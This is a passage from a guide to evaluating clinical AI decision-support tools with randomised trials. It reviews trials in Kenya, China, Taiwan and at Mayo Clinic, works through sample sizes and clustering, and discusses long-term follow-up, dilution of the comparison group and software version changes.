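| 90 | 1.89 | 20,400 | 227 |
| 300 | 3.99 | 43,100 | 144 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 118,700 | 119 |

Running the trial longer with the same clinicians soon stops helping. The trial needs more than 108 clinicians per arm (10,800 × 0.01), however many patients each one sees, so a department with 20 doctors cannot answer this question alone.

The two formulas also show when randomising clinicians requires a smaller sample than randomising patients. With a design effect of 1.89, it does so only if contamination exceeds about 27%. Investigators may still prefer to randomise clinicians when they expect less contamination than that, because they will rarely know how much occurred and cannot correct the estimate for it.

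The value of ρ depends heavily on the outcome. *Effect of a Multifaceted Quality Improvement Intervention on Hospital Personnel Adherence* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports a ρ of 0.02 for an overall score of stroke care quality in 40 Chinese hospitals, but 0.36 for the prevention of blood clots in the legs, which some hospitals did routinely and others seldom did. With 120 patients per hospital, a ρ of 0.36 gives a design effect of about 44, so each hospital's patients provide about as much information as three unrelated patients.

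Investigators who are unsure of ρ often choose a high value to be safe, which can make a trial needlessly large. Tishkovskaya (2023) found that estimating ρ with a statistical model and expert knowledge would probably give a smaller sample on average.

### Kenya: 103 clinical officers

The Kenyan trial tested AI Consult, the language model that comments on clinicians' notes, at 16 Penda Health clinics between April and July 2025. The trial randomised clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Of these officers, 52 had the software and 51 did not. The software gave advice automatically.

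Treatment failure meant that within 14 days a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who did not know the patient's group made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14. Two family physicians, who also did not know the group, then judged each reported event.

| | AI Consult | Control |
|---|---|---|
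| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |

The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% CI 0.55 to 1.08), so the trial did not establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, assuming a design effect of 1.5. An odds ratio of 0.77 corresponds to a smaller fall, from 2.0% to about 1.55%, which the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting.

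### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The raw percentages give an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly in favour of the control group, whereas the adjusted figure favours the AI. This is probably because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If failures were more common at clinics where the AI group was larger, the AI group would look worse overall even if the software helped at every clinic.

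An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen:

| Treatment failures | AI | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) |

The AI group has a quarter fewer failures at each clinic but about 30% more overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic with more failures. The adjusted analysis in Kenya accounted for differences between clinics and between clinical officers. Adjusting for officers also matters because a few busy officers with many failures can shift the raw percentage.

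The adjusted result is the better estimate, but the change of direction is a reason for caution. With 196 failures across 16 clinics, the model estimated each clinic's usual rate from an average of about 12 failures. Estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the model pulled each clinic's estimate towards the average. Investigators can reduce the problem by randomising clinicians separately within each clinic, so that every clinic has similar numbers in both groups.

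The analysis also left out 560 patients who saw more than one clinical officer, 306 of them because the officers belonged to different groups. Some of these second consultations were follow-up reviews. If patients who recovered poorly were more likely to see a second officer, the exclusions removed some of the failures the analysis was meant to count.

### Better notes without better prescribing

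Family physicians rated the notes from 2,000 consultations. The odds of an appropriate recorded diagnosis were 74% higher with the AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. The University of Birmingham, whose researchers helped run the trial, announced the result under the title *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

That title goes a little beyond the evidence. Officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the gain may reflect better written records rather than better care. Measures closer to treatment showed no clear improvement. Among patients with a fever whose antibiotic use was assessed, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group received the correct treatment. New diagnoses of high blood pressure were no more common with the AI (4.7% against 5.5%). Some of these comparisons included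 few patients, so modest improvements remain possible.

### The audit of 1,000 red alerts

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the AI's red alerts, which signal critical concerns. They rated 91.8% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians judged the officer's decision unjustified in 71.6%.

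The paper's flow diagram gives the counts behind these percentages, and they agree with the text:

| | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice rated safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Advice rated neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Advice rated unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| All advice | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Officer's decision judged justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |

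Officers were somewhat able to tell safe advice from unsafe advice, disregarding 22% of the former and 40% of the latter. But they still over-relied on the advice, following it at least partly in 25 of the 42 cases where it was unsafe.

The 71.6% is the share of cases in which the panel judged the officer's response to the advice "unjustified", not the share of patients who received the wrong treatment. In 701 of these 716 cases, the officer had followed the advice only partly or not at all. The panel judged 180 of the fully followed cases justified, exactly the number in which it had rated the advice safe. Its verdicts may therefore largely repeat its opinion of the advice. Physicians who had first written down their own plan, without seeing the AI's, might have accepted more of the officers' decisions.

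Even so, the audit suggests why the effect on patients was small. If the panel was right, officers ignored or only partly used most of the good advice they received about their most worrying cases.

### Why rare outcomes would need over 100,000 patients

Hospital admission and death matter more than a return visit, but only 31 patients in the trial were admitted or died, 14 with the AI and 17 without. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in these events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

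The sample size formula gives a similar result. To detect a fall of a quarter, from 0.37% to 0.28%, a trial would need about 59,000 patients per arm, or 118,000 in all, before allowing for clustering. At the 16 clinics' enrolment rate, recruiting that many would take nearly three years. The clinics would probably have replaced the language model by then, so the investigators would have to specify in advance whether to count patients seen after the change.

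### China: 77 hospitals

The largest reported effect on outcomes that matter to patients comes from GOLDEN BRIDGE II, a trial among people admitted to Chinese hospitals within seven days of an ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blocked artery. *Effect of a clinical decision support system on stroke care quality* (Zhang, Ding and Jing, 2026) reports results for 21,603 patients. At 38 hospitals, software analysed brain scans, classified the likely cause of the stroke and recommended treatment, while another 39 hospitals gave usual care.

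The main outcome was a new vascular event, meaning another stroke, a heart attack or death from vascular disease.

| | Decision support | Usual care | Adjusted hazard ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vascular event within 3 months | 320 (2.9%) | 416 (3.9%) | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) |
| New vascular event within 12 months | 440 (4.0%) | 576 (5.5%) | 0.73 (0.56 to 0.95) |

This is about one event avoided for every 95 patients at three months and one for every 68 at a year. The width of the three-month interval corresponds to a design effect of about 2.6, so the 21,603 patients provided about as much information as 8,200 independent patients would have.

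Disability and deaths from all causes did not differ significantly between the groups, but this doesn't contradict the main result. If a third of the avoided events would have left a patient disabled, disability would fall by about 0.35 percentage points. Around a fifth of patients in the earlier trial by Wang and colleagues were disabled at three months, and at that rate chance alone would typically shift the difference between the groups by 0.5 points or more.

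*AI-based clinical decision support system reduces new vascular events and mortality* (2025), an early NeuroNews report on a conference presentation, gives a hazard ratio for death of 0.78 at six months (P = 0.007). Treating all the patients as independent gives almost the same P value, but accounting for the clustering implied by the trial's main result would raise it to about 0.10. The published paper replaces the claim of fewer deaths, and an evaluator should not cite the trial as evidence that the software saves lives.

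### Can better care explain fewer events?

Care quality, measured as the share of recommended steps that patients received out of those they were eligible for, rose from 89.8% to 91.4%. NeuroNews' *AI-based decision support system helps improve post-stroke vascular outcomes at three months* reports that the score combined eight measures from the start of the hospital stay with five at discharge. Patients were eligible for about 7.6 of these on average, so a rise of 1.6 points means about one extra step for every eight patients.

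| Per 1,000 patients, within three months | Events avoided |
|---|---|
| If each extra step cut one patient's risk by a quarter | 1.2 |
| If each extra step removed one patient's entire risk | 4.8 |
| Observed in the trial | 10.5 |

Even perfect treatments would explain less than half of the fall, assuming the extra steps went to patients at average risk. Under a more realistic assumption, they would explain about a tenth. The lower end of the confidence interval is about 2.8 events avoided per 1,000, so the true effect could be much smaller than the estimate, which would leave less to explain.

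The quality result is less certain than it looks. Its published odds ratio is 1.21, with an interval of 1.17 to 1.26, only slightly wider than the 1.17 to 1.25 obtained by ignoring clustering. Hospitals differ a good deal in how they deliver care, and properly allowing for those differences would probably widen the interval considerably.

The software may also have improved care in ways the score did not measure. Giving a patient any suitable drug to prevent clots meets the standard, but knowing the cause of the stroke may help a doctor choose a better one, which could have lasting effects. Between three and twelve months, a further 1.1% of patients at the hospitals with the software had a new event, compared with 1.5% at the others. But the investigators acknowledge that better outpatient care at the hospitals with the software could also explain this difference.

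### Open-label assessment and a bundle of changes

*Rationale and design of the GOLDEN BRIDGE II* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial as open-label, meaning that staff knew which group their hospital was in. This could bias the result, because staff may unintentionally enrol milder cases at hospitals with the software, or investigate new symptoms less thoroughly if they expect patients to do well. Assessors who do not know the group can judge the reported events fairly, but they cannot count a small stroke that was missed because nobody ordered a scan.

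The results also cover only 77 of the 80 randomised hospitals, and about 1,370 patients did not complete the year of follow-up, more than the 1,016 who had an event. These problems make the size of the benefit less certain than the confidence interval suggests. They don't show that the result is wrong, and an analysis that used one result per hospital also favoured the software (P = 0.003).

A harder problem is that the hospitals received several things at once, so nobody can tell from this trial how much of the effect came from the scan analysis. Li and colleagues call the intervention "multifaceted", and BMJ Group, the journal's publisher, notes that doctors were trained to use the system. The intervention also included guideline-based recommendations, which do not necessarily need AI.

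This question is pressing because Wang and colleagues had earlier found a similar benefit in a trial without any AI. Twenty hospitals received written care protocols, a quality coordinator and regular performance feedback, and 20 others gave usual care.

| | Earlier trial, no AI | GOLDEN BRIDGE II |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in care quality score | 84.8% to 88.2% | 89.8% to 91.4% |
| New vascular events at 3 months | 5.3% to 3.9% | 3.9% to 2.9% |
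| Hazard ratio at 3 months (95% CI) | 0.65 (0.49 to 0.86) | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) |

(Each pair of percentages gives the control group first, then the intervention group.) Wang and colleagues also noticed that patients had benefited far more than the quality score would predict. They suggested that the programme had improved stroke care in general. In that trial, the staff who telephoned patients did not know which group each patient was in, so biased assessment is a less likely explanation.

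A third group of hospitals, given the training and the guideline prompts but not the scan analysis, would have helped to isolate the AI's contribution. Knowing that contribution matters a great deal to a hospital that plans to buy the software and skip the training, but less to one that wants fewer strokes and is willing to adopt the whole package.

### Taiwan: 15,965 patients

The first large trial to report fewer deaths came from Taiwan. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that uses an electrocardiogram to estimate a patient's risk of death. The trial randomised 15,965 patients under the care of 39 physicians. If a patient in the intervention group had a high-risk result, the physician received a report and a warning message.

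Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group and 4.3% of the control group had died (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% CI 0.70 to 0.99). Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk electrocardiograms (hazard ratio 0.69, 95% CI 0.53 to 0.90), as expected, because only their physicians received warnings.

The threshold flagged about 10% of hospital patients. If a 31% relative reduction in deaths among them lowered mortality in the whole group by 0.7 percentage points, about 23% of flagged patients in the control group must have died (0.007 / (0.10 × 0.31)). That rate is high but plausible for patients flagged because they seemed likely to die.

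The reason for the benefit is less clear. Flagged patients received more intensive care, and Lin told the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023) that the alerts helped most when signs of illness were less obvious. Cardiac deaths among flagged patients fell from 2.4% to 0.2%. But the calculation above implies that deaths from all causes fell by about 7 points, so roughly two-thirds of the deaths prevented would have to be from other causes, such as infection. Closer attention from doctors could prevent those deaths, though one would not expect a heart tracing to have such a large effect on them.

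Because both groups shared physicians and intensive care beds, the measured difference in outcomes could be too small or too large. Physicians who learned from the alerts may have looked more closely at control patients' electrocardiograms, which would hide some of the benefit. If a flagged patient took the last intensive care bed, an equally ill control patient may have gone without, and that harm would make the software look more beneficial than it was. Randomising whole hospitals would avoid this error.

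The physicians knew which patients had alerts. According to Syfrah, a website that reproduces trial registrations, only the patients did not know. This matters less here than in China, because recording a death takes little judgement. Several investigators may profit from the software if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system adopt it.

### What followed the Taiwanese trial

Another Taiwanese trial tested alerts for the type of heart attack that needs an artery reopened urgently. The 2025 review *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that the trial included 43,234 patients. In the emergency department, the median time from arrival to treatment fell from 96 to 82 minutes. Time to treatment is a process measure, but there is good reason to think faster treatment helps these patients.

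The inpatient trial by Tsai and colleagues found no difference in deaths, but its software was designed to detect a treatable long-term condition, whereas the 2024 model was designed to identify patients in immediate danger, so the trial is not a failed replication. To replicate the 2024 result, an independent team would need to test the mortality alert at other hospitals. The 2026 review of internal medicine by Taj and colleagues still lists the 2024 trial as the only randomised one with a mortality benefit as its primary result.

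### What the three trials asked of clinicians

| | Kenya | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit randomised | Clinical officer | Hospital | Patient |
| Advice | Comments on every consultation | Scan analysis, cause of stroke and recommended treatment | Warning about roughly one patient in ten |
| Clinician's task | Read each comment and accept or reject it | Learn the system and apply its recommendations | Reassess the patient and decide what to do |
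| Main outcome in the control group | 2.0% at 14 days | 3.9% at 3 months | 4.3% at 90 days |
| Patients with the outcome, both groups | 196 | 736 | About 630 |
| Relative effect (95% CI) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) | 0.74 (0.58 to 0.93) | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |

It is tempting to count these as two successes and one failure and to look for what went wrong in Kenya. But the three estimates are close together and their intervals overlap widely. The Kenyan trial had less than a third as many patients with the outcome as either of the others, which may be the main reason its result was not significant. (Its estimate is also the least secure, because it depends on the adjustment for clinics.)

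There are still good reasons to expect real differences between the trials. Most of the Kenyan patients had minor illnesses and would have recovered with ordinary care. The Chinese patients all had a condition for which effective preventive drugs exist, and their doctors received specific recommendations. In Taiwan, the warnings concerned a small group at very high risk, and each was only a prompt for the physician to reassess the patient. Clinical officers in Kenya, by contrast, had to respond to comments throughout the day and often used only part of the advice.

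In a trial of alerts, patients who are never flagged add chance variation but little information about the benefit, because their care hardly changes. If the software also runs in the control group without showing its alerts, the investigators can make the main comparison between flagged patients in the two arms. With the Taiwanese figures, detecting the effect on deaths among all patients would take about 12,100 patients per arm. Comparing only flagged patients would take about 490 per arm, which means running the software on about 4,900 electrocardiograms in each. The investigators should still count deaths among unflagged patients, in case the alerts draw staff and beds away from them.

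## Following patients for years after the trial ends

After a trial's planned follow-up ends, investigators can often keep counting outcomes in both groups for another decade at little cost, because registries already record deaths, cancers and hospital stays. Keeping the two groups' care different for that long is harder, and the software will probably change several times in that period.

### Linking participants to registries

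To extend a trial by record linkage, investigators send participants' identifying details to a registry, which returns any deaths, cancers or hospital admissions it has on file. They then compare the groups as originally randomised. *Assessment of Long-term Follow-up of Randomized Trial Participants* (Fitzpatrick, Perrier and colleagues, 2018) found 113 trials extended this way, by a median of eight years. Extending one Scottish trial of a cholesterol drug cost £15,000 for 6,595 people, or about £2.30 each.

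Extra years of follow-up can reveal harms the original trial missed. Of 155 analyses, 16 found significant harm, and in 14 of these the harm became significant only after the original trial had ended. For example, some patients who had radiotherapy later developed second cancers. In another 12 analyses, a benefit that the trial had shown disappeared. Chance alone would produce about four findings of harm (2.5% of 155), so most of the 16 are probably real. But only 19 of the 113 reports described the extension as part of the original plan, so some investigators may have chosen their outcomes after seeing the data.

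Registries mostly record major events and usually lack blood pressure and laboratory results. Even some event records are unreliable. *The reporting of health systems data use in primary results publications* (Thompson, Bobou and colleagues, 2025) mentions a British trial in which only 3% of the emergency visits in health records matched what participants had reported. An evaluator can test a registry by checking whether it contains the events that the trial recorded. *Are Routinely Collected NHS Administrative Records Suitable for Endpoint Identification* describes such a check for deaths, heart attacks and strokes in the Scottish trial.

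### What to arrange before the first patient joins

The consent form should name the kinds of record and the number of years of follow-up. The 2025 protocol *Improving outcomeS for Women diagnosed with early breast cancer* includes consent for up to 15 years of follow-up through hospital and death records, although this follow-up is not yet funded. The Scottish participants had agreed to access to their medical records, but the form did not mention computerised records, so the investigators needed approval from both an ethics committee and a national privacy committee.

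A national health number makes it much easier to match trial participants to their records, but *The challenges of long-term follow-up data collection* found that only 18 of 34 British breast cancer trials recorded it. Without one, a registry can estimate the most likely match from name, date of birth and postcode, as the Scottish registries did. Eight of the 49 publications that Thompson and colleagues reviewed reported the share of participants successfully linked, and it was at least 96% in each, though it may have been lower in the other 41.

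Getting permission to access patients' records can take longer than the trial. In the pilot trial *Models of housing and support to reduce risks of COVID-19 infection*, every participant agreed to have their records linked, but after about two years of discussions with England's health service, the investigators had not been able to start. Evaluators should apply for access while designing the trial and decide who will keep the file that connects trial numbers to names, and for how long.

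### The liver disease trial

Mayo Clinic's trial of electrocardiogram software for advanced liver disease shows how much it matters which patients the investigators follow. Liver scarring affects the heart's electrical signals, and the software looks for those changes in routine tracings. Simonetto, Rushlow and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in January 2026, and *Listening to the Heart to Identify Liver Fibrosis* (Boateng and Duong, 2026) summarises them. The trial randomised 98 primary care teams, whose patients included 15,596 eligible adults.

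| New diagnosis of advanced liver disease within 180 days | AI results sent | Usual care | Odds ratio (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.09 (1.22 to 3.55) |
| Patients with a positive AI result | 4.4% | 1.1% | 4.37 (1.94 to 9.88) |

The trial did not measure liver failure, liver cancer or death. Mayo Clinic quoted Rushlow as saying that the technology "may have saved lives" in some cases, and announced that the researchers would follow the newly diagnosed patients for two years. No results from that follow-up seem to have appeared yet.

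Following only the diagnosed patients cannot show whether the software helped, for the same reason that survival among diagnosed women is misleading in breast screening. The percentages correspond to about 80 diagnosed patients in the AI group and 40 under usual care. Suppose 40 patients in each group have fairly severe disease that doctors would find anyway, and 8 of those 40 (20%) develop a serious complication within two years. The AI finds 40 more people with milder disease, and 2 of them (5%) have a complication. The complication rate among diagnosed patients is then 12.5% (10 in 80) with the AI and 20% (8 in 40) without it, even if treatment helped nobody. The usual care group also has 40 people with mild disease, but the follow-up would leave them out because they have no diagnosis.

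The researchers could avoid this error by following all 15,596 patients, but two years would be too short and even ten might not be enough. If 2% of patients have undiagnosed advanced disease, 40% of these would have a complication within ten years, and treatment halves the risk for the 40 whom the AI finds, there would be about 64 complications under usual care and 56 with the AI. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of 11, so a trial would need about 15 times as many patients to detect an effect this small reliably.

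Linkage would also raise a consent problem. Olofson, Lennon and colleagues report in *Detection of Undiagnosed Liver Cirrhosis via Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiogram (DULCE)* that only clinicians gave consent, and that the investigators took outcomes from Mayo's own records. The investigators excluded patients who had refused research use of their records, but sending the remaining patients' names to an outside registry would probably need separate approval. This problem is common in trials that randomise clinicians or clinics.

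### When the comparison group gets the AI too

Suppose the yearly risk of stroke is 2.0% without AI and 1.6% with it, and the hospital gives the software to everyone after year two.

| Risk of stroke | AI from the start | AI from year three | Never AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of years 1 and 2 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Each of years 3 to 5 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Five-year total | 8.0% | 8.8% | 10.0% |

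(These are simple sums. Counting only first strokes gives about 7.7%, 8.5% and 9.6%.)

The measured difference over five years would be 0.8 percentage points, when the true effect is 2.0. In general, if all the controls switch after s of the T years and the yearly effect is constant, the measured difference is s/T (here two-fifths) of the true effect. If only a share u of the controls switch, the fraction is 1 − u(1 − s/T). If half of them switch, the measured difference would be 1.4 points.

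Longer follow-up can even make such a trial less informative. The gap stays at 0.8 points after year two, but strokes keep occurring in both groups and add chance variation. By the earlier sample size formula, detecting the gap takes about 8,500 patients per group at two years and 18,800 at five. If the comparison lasted all five years, 3,200 per group would be enough at that point. The investigators should therefore use the comparison just before the switch as their main result and report the later one separately.

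It is safer to keep every clinic in its original group and record when each one adopted the software than to leave out control clinics that adopted it early. Those clinics may be better organised than the rest, and removing them undoes the randomisation. Such records are rare. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that 18 of the 113 extensions had data on treatment after the trial, and only seven used those data. For AI, the records also have to cover unofficial use, since a doctor in a control clinic can consult a public chatbot.

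### Why screening can still show a late benefit

In screening, a benefit from the trial period may appear only after the control group has switched to AI-supported screening. In a hypothetical example, each year of AI-supported mammography saves 10 women per 100,000 by finding their tumours early. Without it, two of them would have died in each of years four to eight after screening.

| Deaths avoided per 100,000 by the end of | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 7 | Year 10 |
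|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls get AI from year three | 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Controls never get AI | 0 | 2 | 12 | 40 |

The benefit of the first two years of screening is not visible at two years but is fully visible at ten, even though the control group has by then had the AI for eight years. If follow-up had ended when the control group started using the AI, the trial would have missed this benefit.

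The example assumes that by year three it was too late to treat the controls' missed tumours successfully. If the AI could still find half of them in time, the final difference would be 10 deaths per 100,000. Both groups were also screened later in the British trial of mammography from age 40, because the women became eligible for the national programme at around 50. This may be why the trial's relative reduction in deaths faded while the absolute reduction lasted.

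### Ways to keep a comparison group

| Arrangement | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed rollout in random order | Effects that appear before the last clinics start | No clinic without AI remains at the end |
| A small group of clinics left without AI | Lasting effects compared with no AI | Imprecise, and harder to justify as evidence of benefit grows |
| Random choice between old and new versions at each update | Whether each update helps | Gives no direct comparison with no AI |

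Suppose 20 clinics start using the tool in five groups, six months apart. The first group uses it for two years before the last group starts, and after that the trial has the dilution problem described above. A hospital that wants a longer comparison has to slow the rollout.

If only a tenth of patients go without the AI, the estimate of its effect is much less precise than with an even split. The chance variation depends on 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of patients with and without the AI. To match the precision of an even split, a 90:10 split therefore needs about 2.8 times as many patients in total, and an 80:20 split about 1.6 times as many. The number of clinics often limits precision more than the number of patients. In a network of 20 clinics, only two would go without the AI, and a new doctor at one of them could change the result.

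Randomising between versions gives everyone in the trial some version of the software. To estimate the effect against no AI, the evaluator adds up the effects from successive comparisons, starting with version 1 against no AI, then version 2 against version 1, and so on. Each comparison adds uncertainty, so if four comparisons each have a standard error of 0.5 points, their total has a standard error of 1.0 (0.5 × √4). Adding the effects is also valid only if an update tested on one year's patients would have had the same effect on another year's.

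Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge", in which some clinicians always have the AI advice, some never do, some start at staggered dates and some stop at staggered dates. With five periods, their formula assigns about 15% of clinicians to never have the advice, 12% to always have it, 42% to start and 30% to stop. This design separates the effect of first use from the effect of long use. But in the last period, only the "always" and "never" groups, 27% of clinicians, can be used to estimate the overall effect. They suggest a simpler two-group trial when there are few clinicians.

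### Whether it is right to withhold the tool

Suppose a network sees 20,000 patients a year and leaves 2,000 of them without the AI as a comparison group. If the AI lowers the yearly risk of stroke from 2.0% to 1.6%, those 2,000 patients have 8 more strokes a year than they would have had with it. If it instead raises the risk to 2.2%, the other 18,000 have 36 extra strokes a year, and without the comparison group the network might never find out.

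Withholding a tool is therefore easiest to justify when people believe in it because of its accuracy or its effect on the care process, as they did with computer-aided detection for mammograms. Giving clinics the tool in random order is also fair if trainers or licences are in short supply. But patients at the waiting clinics seldom get a say, and some cannot go elsewhere. This objection becomes much stronger once a trial has shown a benefit to patients, as the Chinese stroke trial did over twelve months. A hospital could still justify withholding the scan analysis alone, because no one knows how much of that benefit came from it.

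Withholding results that already exist is harder to defend than not running the software. In the liver trial, about 1,300 usual care patients had a positive AI result, and the protocol did not provide for telling their clinicians. If the clinicians had been told, roughly 40 more of these patients might have received a diagnosis within six months. Investigators could release such results once the main comparison is complete, but this would begin to dilute the long-term comparison. Before the trial starts, they should set a date for deciding whether to release the results and a rule for ending the comparison early, and give both to an independent committee.

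### When the software changes every few months

An evaluator has to choose between asking what one version does and asking what happens if a hospital always uses the current version. Suppose that version A lowers yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points and runs for one year, version B lowers it by 0.4 for two years, and version C by 0.6 for two years. The policy of using the current version has an average effect of

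(0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2) / 5 = 0.44 points a year

A hospital deciding whether to renew its contract needs this figure and some reason to expect that future updates will resemble past ones. A regulator assessing version C needs to know the effect of C alone, which is hard to isolate for late outcomes because a stroke in year five may result partly from advice that version A gave in year one.

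The 2026 review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* recommends that trials freeze the software version and set the alert threshold centrally, so that differences between regions do not reflect different software. This design gives a clear answer, but possibly about a version that nobody uses by the time investigators can count deaths.

Another review from 2026, *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, suggests platform trials, in which investigators can add new versions of a system as trial groups and retire old ones under a single protocol. Each new version needs controls from the same period, or an improvement in ordinary care will look like an effect of the update. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (2025) goes further and proposes testing systems that keep changing during the trial. It cites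 as a precedent early drug trials that adjust doses as results arrive. The precedent is of limited help here because those trials get results from each patient quickly, while a system cannot learn from five-year outcomes until five years have passed.

### Reusing an earlier trial for a new version

*Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a trial design called BRIDGE for models that pick out high-risk patients. Investigators run a new version of a model on data from the old version's trial. They reuse the results of patients whom both versions flag, and recruit new patients mainly from those whom only the new version flags.

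Reusing the first trial's patients saves more when the model versions agree more closely. For two breast cancer risk models, 46.6% of the patients in the newer model's top 5% were also in the older one's. When the older model had learned to estimate breast density instead of cancer risk, the overlap was only 2.5%. In simulated screening trials, BRIDGE cut recruitment by 46.6% and saved more than $2.8 million. If registries have kept following the first trial's patients, reuse could also provide some long-term outcome data for a new version from its first day.

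The method requires the patients, outcomes and treatments to be comparable in both trials. It also assumes that clinicians follow recommendations from both versions in the same way. This is a strong assumption for decision support, because clinicians often depart from the advice and may trust a new version more or less than the old one.

Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, allow for changes in trust when they use the earlier trial to calculate the best and worst results a new version could have. They assume that a more accurate model never makes the outcome worse when its output for a patient is the same, and that clinicians who receive no alert act as they would without the software. Their method is weak for patients whom no tested version flagged. If the new version alerts on 2% of patients for the first time, the trial has no data on how they fare after an alert. Their mortality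 could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the range for the whole population is at least 2 percentage points wide. The Taiwanese mortality alert lowered deaths by 0.7 percentage points, so that range would be too wide to judge its successor.

Chen and Oberst therefore advise testing several versions in one trial, ideally with different thresholds. This reduces the number of patients whom no version has flagged. It also lets researchers check the assumptions. If the assumptions hold, then among patients for whom two versions give the same output, those with the more accurate version should do at least as well as the others.

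### What to log at each update

Feng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *AI and mobile technologies for population-level chronic disease prevention*, ask researchers to document what happens when an algorithm or vendor changes, and to set clear rules for recalibrating or withdrawing a system. The records that Kirchhoff and colleagues propose already cover the software version and staffing. For long follow-up, the log also needs:

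- the alert threshold, and the date on which each clinic changed it or the version
- for a language model, the standing instructions given to it
- the original scan, tracing or note, so that investigators can run later versions on it
- the outputs of both versions on the same patients for a few weeks around the update
- any change in training or screen layout at the same time

The outputs deserve particular care because a vendor may withdraw an old model, after which nobody can reproduce its advice.

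### Missing patients and deaths from other causes

Even with linkage, some patients are lost to follow-up because they emigrate, change their names or use hospitals outside the registry. This biases the comparison most when the losses differ between the groups. In the liver trial, patients with a diagnosis would return for check-ups, so Mayo's records would capture more of their complications. If 5% of each group had a complication and the records captured 95% of cases in the AI group and 85% in the other, the rates would appear to be 4.75% and 4.25%, and the software would seem to raise the risk by 12%. Death registries are less prone to this error because they record deaths regardless of whether or where patients attend a clinic.

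Deaths from other causes can also make a helpful system look harmful. Suppose each group has 1,000 elderly patients, and infections kill 300 under usual care and 200 with the AI. If a tenth of the survivors later have a stroke, there will be 70 strokes under usual care and 80 with the AI, because more people lived long enough to have one. The usual survival curve treats patients who died as if they had left the study, so it would give a stroke risk of 10% in both groups. The investigators should instead report the share of all patients who had a stroke, alongside deaths from every cause.

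### Effects that grow or fade

A single hazard ratio assumes the relative effect is constant over time. Suppose patients receiving usual care have a 2.0% risk every year, while patients in the AI group have a 3.0% risk in the first year, when early diagnoses lead to risky operations, and a 1.6% risk each year after that.

| Length of follow-up | Usual care | AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1.50 |
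| 2 years | 4.0% | 4.6% | 1.15 |
| 5 years | 10.0% | 9.4% | 0.94 |
| 10 years | 20.0% | 17.4% | 0.87 |

The same software looks harmful, slightly beneficial or clearly beneficial depending on when the trial stops. Investigators should publish the total risk in each group at several dates chosen in advance. They can also compare the average time patients live without an event during the first five years, because this comparison does not require the effect to be constant over time.

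Calculating a separate hazard ratio for each year can also mislead, because if the AI prevents early deaths among frail patients, more of them remain at risk later. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients in each group are frail, that only frail patients die, and that half of those still alive die each year under usual care. The AI lowers deaths in the first year from 50 to 30 and then has no effect. The AI group therefore starts the second year with 70 frail patients, of whom 35 die, while the usual-care group starts with 50, of whom 25 die. The death rate that year is about 37% higher in the AI group, even though the AI harmed nobody and total deaths over the two years are 65 with the AI and 75 without it.

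When a benefit really fades, staggered starting dates help to find the cause. Suppose the AI improved accuracy by 8 points when the trial began, but after six months it adds 3 points for clinicians who have used it throughout and 5 for those just starting. Wang and Baiocchi's method attributes 3 of the 5 lost points to changed circumstances, such as different patients, and 2 to how clinicians have adapted to the advice. The method assumes that the software stayed the same. If the vendor updated it during those six months, the 3 points attributed to changed circumstances also include the effect of the update.

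## Judging a rollout that was not randomised

Most hospitals start using an AI system without randomising anyone. Ceccarelli and colleagues found only 15 randomised trials, across all of healthcare, of AI that makes predictions or supports decisions. Saleem and colleagues could assess the evaluation methods of 20 emergency department studies, and only two of those examined a system after it was implemented. Anyone evaluating a system after a rollout without randomisation has to estimate what would have happened without it. Every method for doing this relies on an assumption that can't be proven from the data, although the data can sometimes show that it is wrong.

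| Method | What stands in for "without AI" | Key assumption | A sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
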